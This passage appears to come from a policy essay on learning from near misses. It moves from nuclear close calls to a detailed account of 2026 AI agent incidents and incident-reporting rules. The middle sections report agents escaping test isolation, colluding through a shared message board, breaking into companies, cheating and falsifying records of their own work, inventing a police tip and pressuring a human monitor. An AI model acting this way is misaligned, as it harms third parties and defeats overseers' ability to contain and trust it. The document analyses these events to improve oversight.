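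The Soviet submarine B-59 is an example of what he means by luck. On October 27, 1962, American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force it to the surface, and its crew could not contact Moscow. According to Nautilus, a popular science magazine, two of the submarine's three senior officers wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. This account depends largely on what crew members said decades later, and historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing. But Arkhipov was aboard only because he was chief of staff of a group of four submarines and had to travel on one of them.

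Kennedy's advisers did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, learned only in 1992 that the Soviets had also had short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, which they might have used against an American invasion. Officials who praised their own management of the crisis did so without knowing these facts. Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

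Some scholars think the danger was much smaller. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes a school of thought that considers the threat of nuclear use generally remote, and Chatham House (2022) notes that people still dispute which events were close calls. The institute also observes that human judgment often prevented nuclear use. That could be seen as a barrier working or as good luck.

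In 2014, Chatham House researchers listed 13 cases of near nuclear use. If each had carried a 50% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been $0.5^{13}$, or about 1 in 8,000. With a 5% chance each, it would have been about 51%. So most of the cases probably carried less than a 50% chance of war, though even a 5% chance of nuclear war is terrible.

The list is also incomplete. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that classified records hide some close calls, so the known number is only a minimum. Finding more would suggest that dangerous situations arise more often than people thought, but also that each one was less dangerous, because the world would have survived more of them.

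### What eighty quiet years can show

If the risk of nuclear war were the same every year, the rule of three would put its upper bound after 80 years without one at about 3.75% a year. That excludes a 10% annual risk, which would produce a record that long only about once in 4,600 tries. The record cannot distinguish between the estimates that people argue about. The chance of 80 years without nuclear war is 45% if the annual risk is 1%, and 92% if it is 0.1%.

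Anyone who wants a single number has to bring in a starting estimate. A convenient way to do so is to express it as imaginary experience, as if one had already seen $a$ wars in $m$ years. The starting estimate is then $a/m$, and after 80 quiet years it becomes

$$\frac{a}{m+80}.$$

| Starting estimate per year | Imaginary experience | Estimate after 80 quiet years | Chance of war in the next 80 |
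|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 war in 2 years | 1.2% | 50% |
| 2% | 1 war in 50 years | 0.8% | 38% |
| 2% | 10 wars in 500 years | 1.7% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 1 war in 1,000 years | 0.09% | 7% |

The last column allows for uncertainty about the true rate. All four people have seen the same 80 years of history. The person in the first row, who began with almost no opinion, has learned a great deal but still puts the probability of war in the next 80 years at one half. The person in the last row has hardly learned anything, because 80 real years add little to the thousand imaginary years behind the starting estimate. The people in the two middle rows began with the same estimate, but the more confident one ends up much more worried.

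The calculation also assumes that the risk was the same every year, which is plainly false. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, that crisis alone carried as much risk as 80 years at about 0.5% to 0.9% a year. Survivors may also underestimate the risk of the very worst wars, as with other disasters that leave few observers.

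The alternative is to study the paths to war. *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021) brings together four approaches: historical cases, expert judgment, the study of complex systems, and the risk analysis engineers use for reactors. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, is the main advocate of the last approach. He admits that it fits nuclear deterrence imperfectly, because a cooling pump in a reactor either works or has failed, while a crisis can be more or less dangerous.

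In 2008 he estimated the risk from crises like the one over Cuba in four steps. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started one, or 6% a year, and assumed that one in three would grow into a full crisis. He then put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this leads to all-out war at 10% to 50% as well. The product is

$$0.06 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times (0.1 \text{ to } 0.5) \times (0.1 \text{ to } 0.5) \approx 0.0002 \text{ to } 0.005 \text{ a year}.$$

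The first two factors come from a few historical events, and the last two are judgments about things that have never happened. The lower figure implies about a 2% chance of all-out war over 80 years, and the upper figure about 33%. Even at the upper figure, the chance of avoiding all-out war for that long would be about two in three.

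## What was learned from the AI agent incidents of 2026

Nuclear strategists have had only a few crises to learn from, years apart. AI developers had much more to learn from in 2026, when it emerged that agents under test had broken into several companies, sent the police a false tip and filed visa applications on a live government website. Developers survived all of these failures and so could learn from them, but whether anyone became safer depends on the five steps set out at the beginning: noticing an event, recording it, interpreting it, passing on the lesson and acting on it.

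### How OpenAI discovered its part in the attack

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced a break-in. OpenAI, one of its customers, asked the next day whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool at OpenAI flagged strange activity on July 19 in ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials, which give access to user accounts, among files that OpenAI's own agents had saved. When they contacted Hugging Face on July 20, they learned that it had already cancelled two of those credentials while responding to an intrusion. This was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

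The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its software.

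The tool raised the alert of July 19 because it detected agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, not because of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have gone on thinking it was only a customer of the victim.

### The warnings from May to July

OpenAI had seen parts of this before. On May 8, it accidentally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files when the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and left their own, and the service became a message board. On May 26, agents used the service to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden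 access.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. By July 5 the agents had overloaded the service, and responders discovered that the agents had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. It restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet again by a different route.

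People at OpenAI noticed and recorded the early events but failed at the next two steps. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, although one team had seen it in May and another in June. The warning that could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident had stalled in much the same way.

In the July repairs, OpenAI also interpreted the takeover narrowly, treating it as a software flaw and fixing it, which is normal security practice. But the events of May and July had other things in common, including impossible tasks and agents that had found one another. The research model had also been in training while the message board and the forbidden internet access were available, so its training may have rewarded using them.

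When OpenAI later searched the model's written reasoning from one of its training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as those sharing data that agents should not have shared, had risen sharply. A manager who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". This defence is fair for the notes of May 12, since any company that receives many alerts will look careless once one of them turns out to matter. It is weaker for June 27, when the responders had already established that agents were working around their limits during a hacking test.

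### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

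Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been assigned a flaw that could not be exploited, so their task was impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. But they expected a second check to read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the second check.

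In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. If so, developers could have removed the motive by keeping answers off the internet. METR's later account suggests that they would also need to find and remove impossible tasks, and to consider what agents infer about the scoring. METR also found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so testing agents one at a time would have underestimated what they could do together.

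The investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the researchers read dated from July 7 or later. They did not examine the events in May, the later break-in at OpenAI, the safeguards, OpenAI's response or how training had produced the behaviour. So METR did not check the account of missed warnings above, which comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and asked for the access and editorial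 independence that the NTSB has after a plane crash.

Still, OpenAI gave the researchers more than it had first agreed to. The original plan was for two days, and they began with about 285 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent wrote and did. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended with about 1,300. With the extra data, they corrected some basic misunderstandings. For example, they had thought a label in the messages referred to a project phase, but it was the name of the agent organising much of the work.

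The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's software with an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. The power company had the same problem when it used a copy of its agent as the reviewer.

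### What Anthropic found when it searched its records

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the company's model Claude had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

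This is a clear and very fast case of vicarious learning. It also shows how little Anthropic had been looking for such events. The earliest dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it was using, had noticed them. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed either.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models mostly mistook the real companies for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and in all four runs it carried on after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

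Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was cautiously encouraged that the newest model had stopped, but acknowledged that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend. The misunderstanding explains only part of what happened, because Opus 4.7 continued after it had evidence that the system was real.

Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, further weakens the operational explanation. KRDO reported that the institute's agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, mostly with Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, so a wrong setting was not the cause. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar dates the disclosure to August 4 and describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to insert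 malicious code into an open-source project and created fake profiles to pressure the person monitoring it.

The institute counted any unauthorised action in runs where every agent had internet access, and found it in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic counted only break-ins, among all runs in which internet access was possible, and found them in six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Because the two counted differently, the roughly 2,000-fold gap does not necessarily mean that the models behaved that much worse in the institute's runs. A developer who quoted only Anthropic's figure would make such behaviour look extremely rare.

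Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. It missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August because it was collecting material for an outside review by METR. According to SecurityWeek, the transcripts contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

### The false tip and the visa forms

The first search covered only hacking tests. Anthropic then extended it to tests in which models use the live internet for ordinary tasks. It found no equally serious incidents there, then looked for milder ones. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the results, published on October 9, included cases in which models had submitted forms they should not have or got round restrictions on public data.

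In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked the public for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and submitted this as a tip to the police. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police website treated the tip as spam, so no detective saw it.

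In another case, described in Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a government website and submitted it. Altogether, Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications with the State Department. One dates from May 2026, but press accounts disagree about when the other 19 were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a State Department official, dates them to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. All were incomplete, and the department processed none.

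Both cases are near misses in the sense used above. A spam filter and a rule about incomplete forms worked as barriers, but nobody had set them up to stop an AI agent. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective.

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Incident (dates in 2026 unless stated) | Event | Developer found it | Affected party told | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 |
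| Claude breaks into three organisations | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 27 (one could not be reached at first) | July 30 |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |
| Claude files 20 visa applications | One in May; 19 in August 2025 or August 2026 (accounts differ) | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |

The Philadelphia dates come from a police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it, a delay they called "unacceptable", and 72 of those days had passed before Anthropic found it. In the other cases, too, most of the delay came before the developer found the incident. After that, the developer usually told the victim within days.

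That is some defence against the charge that companies withheld bad news, but developers also choose how hard to look for problems. Anthropic had kept the transcripts of its hacking tests, and acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly. In a later letter, Rep. Casar's office asked again whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before July 23, because Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the breach on the day it made the connection, but did not publicly describe the events of May until August.

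The table also omits incidents that nobody has found or published. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public heard about the recent cases from independent researchers, government testers, companies that agents had broken into and the AI firms themselves. California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

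Publishing an account of an incident can create legal risk. A nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Hoefer observes that a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. This gives a company a reason to write less, or to avoid finding out what happened.

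### What the developers changed

OpenAI ended the ExploitGym tests and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also delayed its largest planned training run. It began rebuilding its test environments with two separate layers of network controls, so that agents would not escape if one layer failed. The two layers address the common-cause failures of July only if they are independent, which OpenAI has to test.

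OpenAI also expanded the automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning and tool use. For the most serious alerts, the monitor calls staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for a time, some training. Anthropic agreed to a review by METR. HuffPost Greece reports that after the October findings, the company switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

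In September the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the UK AI Security Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A month earlier, the institute had reported the previous version's attempts on real targets. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, withholding the model made it harder to learn, because the institute could not check before the release whether the new version behaved better.

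### Whether the changes held

OpenAI's first repairs, on July 5 and 6, failed to contain its agents for even the rest of that week. The repairs after the breach were much more extensive, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate is encouraging, but it is based on an incident that OpenAI had already studied in detail, and the next one may look different. In July, agents were also researching how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

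Anthropic's first changes cut internet access for its cyber tests and some other high-risk ones, but the visa forms came from a test of ordinary web tasks, which the changes did not cover. If 19 of the 20 applications date from August 2026, the models filed them after Anthropic had published its account of the three break-ins. If they date from August 2025, all 20 came before the changes and cannot be used to judge whether the changes worked. Anthropic had fixed the kind of test in which it had seen the failure, and it extended the measure to all its internal tests only after finding the failure in another kind.

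In early September OpenAI confirmed another incident, involving a German wiki, according to Infosecurity Magazine. New incidents were therefore still becoming known weeks after the July shutdowns. However, an incident disclosed after a fix counts against the fix only if it also happened after the fix.

Two months without an escape would not prove much either. By the rule of three, a company with that record could rule out only rates above $3/2 = 1.5$ escapes a month, and only if it would have noticed every escape.

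Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, since half of its plan concerns how it trains and monitors models. It will take longer to tell whether those changes work than to check that a network route is blocked.

### Whether the industry is learning in time

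Developers can make a good case that they are learning from survivable failures. OpenAI's announcement led a competitor to discover three previously unknown break-ins within three days. By contrast, the warning from Davis-Besse had not reached Three Mile Island after 18 months. OpenAI published a detailed account of its own mistakes within six weeks, and both companies paused work they had commercial reasons to continue.

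They can also argue that these events are weak evidence about ordinary delegation, because most of them happened in hacking tests with safeguards switched off. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its coding product cut attacks on out-of-bounds systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. The false tip and the visa forms are harder to dismiss this way, because those models were doing the kind of web tasks that people already delegate.

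The evidence is less encouraging for the first steps of learning, noticing and understanding a failure, than for the later ones. Developers found almost every incident by looking back, a week later in the best case and at least seven months later in the worst. Looking back is enough when an agent has filed a form or copied some data, because people can then withdraw the form and change the passwords. It would not prevent irreversible harm unless a milder failure with the same cause had come first and someone had understood it. At OpenAI, milder failures occurred for two months before its agents attacked someone else, but the company understood them only after the attack. On this record, the industry learns quickly only from incidents that have become embarrassing.

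Near misses may also become harder to find. One of the outside investigators called the attack a "major warning shot" in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thought it "might be the last one we get". The July agents wrote their plans on a shared message board and left stolen credentials where OpenAI's staff could find them. If later agents hide their actions better, developers will have fewer incidents to study, and people could easily mistake the decline for progress.

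## Reporting rules and channels now in force for AI

Whether an AI developer has to report an incident depends mostly on how much harm it caused. Laws in the European Union and California require reports of deaths, wrecked infrastructure and similar damage. American federal agencies also seek reports of milder failures, but developers can decline to provide them. Everyone else has to rely on public databases, which mostly collect incidents the press has already reported.

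### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025 to companies that provide the most capable *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

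A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in disrupting critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report has to analyse the root cause and mention any pattern of near misses connected with the incident, so signatories have to report near misses only after something serious has happened.

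The second duty, in Article 73, concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or help run the electricity supply. The provider has 15 days to notify the authorities of the country where an incident occurred, or ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. It must also investigate the incident. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for most such systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products like medical devices.

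Article 73 would not require the power company in the earlier example to report any of its roughly 300 near misses a year, because none causes harm. The company's first report would be due two days after the grid collapsed.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident, and developers do not have to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

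### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

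1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law's threshold for "catastrophic" is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

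California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. This is easy to understand for the first three categories, since nobody was hurt and nothing suggests damage on that scale. The fourth is more arguable, because METR found agents falsifying records of their own actions. But they did so only on a small scale, and the law also requires evidence that a catastrophe has become more likely. The fourth category is the only one that can include an event before any harm has occurred, so it is as close as SB 53 comes to covering near misses.

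The law also lets members of the public report incidents to the same office. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. They must also give employees who work on such risks a way to raise concerns anonymously. The office keeps individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The law does not require anyone to carry out an independent investigation.

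New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's definitions but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish an annual report. Illinois has its own law, SB 315, so developers may have to keep track of several states' rules.

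These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. A rule like California's would have made little difference to the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, even if the tip had counted as a reportable incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, which would have met the deadline.

### What federal agencies want to hear about

Federal agencies have taken a much broader view of what counts as an incident. On October 16, 2026, three of them (CISA, NIST and the NSA) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards, and the National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term a recent executive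 order told federal agencies to use for AI, and does not mean a system beyond human ability.

In this guidance, a *control incident* is a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits or oversight its operator set, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

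These definitions would have covered much more of what is in OpenAI's records from the spring than the state and EU laws would have. The important warnings were two attempts to reach the internet, neither of which hurt anyone. The failed attempt on May 8 looks like a near miss, and the successful one on May 26 looks like a control incident.

The limits can be "explicit or implicit", which also helps cover cases like the one in Philadelphia. Anthropic's instructions did not forbid the model from submitting forms, but no reasonable operator would have wanted it to invent a witness to a murder.

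The word "uninstructed" is more troublesome. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to email a customer list to a stranger, and obeys them. This is a *prompt injection*, and the agencies treat the action as instructed because an adversary directed it. An executive at the security firm Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls this a blind spot. The agencies can reply that such an attack is already a cybersecurity incident, with its own rules. But staff often won't know at first whether an agent acted on hidden text or on its own, and its controls have failed in both cases.

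### The ten practices

The practices follow the course of an incident:

- **Prepare (1 and 2).** Developers limit what each agent can reach, confine communication between agents to intended channels, rehearse incidents and bring in outside auditors. They start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk.
- **Detect (3 and 4).** They monitor the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, keep the logs out of the agents' reach and attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. They also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent gets somewhere it should not be.
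- **Respond (5 and 6).** They preserve the evidence, shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and check whether those were involved.
- **Recover (7).** They do not restart the agents until they have confirmed that the repaired controls work.
- **Report (8, 9 and 10).** They tell the affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

Several of the details relate to failures from the summer. According to National Law Review's summary, the practices for evidence include checking key facts with people and with models from outside the family that caused the incident. METR had to rely on copies of one of the models it was investigating. Before restarting, developers should also verify that the new controls would have caught the old incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. OpenAI restarted its tests in early July without such a check, as far as its report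 shows, and agents escaped again the next day.

The least familiar idea is "training-safe recovery". If a company shuts down an escaped agent and simply resumes training, it may reward the behaviour that led to the escape or teach the model to hide it better. The agencies want developers to design the recovery to avoid both. Aviation has no equivalent because aircraft don't learn from how an incident is handled.

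Under the ninth practice, a developer first meets its legal obligations, for example by reporting a cyberattack to CISA or law enforcement. It can then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with an NSA centre and NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, which other developers would need to know, rather than only on which system it broke into.

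| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Timing | Near misses | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Serious harm or, under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days under the code | Only alongside a serious incident | The developer analyses the cause |
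| EU AI Act, Article 73, from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious harm | 2 to 15 days | No | The provider investigates |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Injury, catastrophe or some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Only some deception | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
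| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, to a state office | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Largely as in California | Annual report |
| Federal guidance of October 2026 | Organisations that train or test advanced agents, to CAISSI and the NSA | Control incidents | Voluntary, after any report the law requires | Yes | The developer investigates and may publish |

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the guidance the government's most detailed on securing AI test environments. The guidance is voluntary, but a National Law Review article expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The same article advises companies to consider running their investigations under a lawyer's direction,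 so that courts cannot easily demand the results. That protects the company but may also keep the findings from competitors who could use them.

### The White House demands disclosure

President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications, and the task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Stan (2026) quotes the task force's leaders as saying "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

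When the task force made this demand, it had no system for receiving the reports. At its first meeting, on October 15, it gave that job to Emil Michael, a senior defence official. The plan, according to a White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, is for "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A *jailbreak* is a user's trick for getting a model to ignore its rules, so this list extends well beyond control incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws. It gave itself 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

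MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, said the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work, and pointed to existing product liability laws. But by the second reported meeting, on November 12, officials were urging agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The officials worried that existing standards for taking action against companies discouraged those companies from sharing information.

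That worry is reasonable. American aviation dealt with the same problem by having NASA, rather than the FAA, receive pilots' reports. The task force has so far kept reporting and enforcement close together. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, enforces consumer protection law and is investigating AI companies. A developer deciding whether to report an embarrassing near miss would want to know whether the FTC will see the report. Asking agencies to be lenient for a year protects developers much less than a safe harbour with written terms.

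CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the November discussion slightly differently, as one about banks, power companies and other critical businesses that come under attack. It also says that Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers' incident reports. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

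### The centre that receives the reports

CAISI is a small organisation to receive these reports. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts it at $15 million and estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million, more than five times that, to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan.

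The number of reports could be large because a near miss includes any event with a foreseeable risk of a control incident, and a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests may see such events constantly. NASA handles more than 8,000 aviation reports a month partly because analysts sort them within days. Sorting AI reports will be harder without an agreed severity scale, which the federal guidance lists as future work.

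The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. According to Associated Press, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If the centre doesn't publish incident reports either, it may learn a good deal from them without any developer benefiting.

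Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the administration could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, but a developer can learn from a competitor's incident only if it trusts the account, and outsiders would find political editing hard to detect.

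More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and the agency's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) names information sharing as an area for future work. In the longer term, NIST intends to update its standard guide to handling computer security incidents and may add a part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. It also wants to set up a community in which organisations can exchange lessons. MeriTalk notes that none of these plans has a deadline.

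### Exchanges within the industry

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from that workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is formally notifying a government body about a particular event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others, meant to prevent future incidents.

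Most of the rules above create only the first. For the second, the leading developers have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2025 they agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These exchanges aren't public, so outsiders can't easily tell how much they contain. Judging by its own account of when it began searching, Anthropic still learned about the Hugging Face breach at the same time as everyone else.

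MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs a site where companies can report incidents in confidence. The site focuses on malicious acts such as tampering with a model or cloning someone's voice, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Cases where an agent misbehaves without an attacker do not fit easily within that focus.

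### Public databases

Anyone can search the two best-known public records of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit research project, accepts submissions from the public, and its editors group news stories and other reports about the same event. It held 1,140 incidents in 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that mostly uses software to find incidents in the news. That year it was adding about 330 incident reports a month, enough to exceed the database's total in under four months. The difference reflects how each one collects and counts incidents more than how often AI systems fail.

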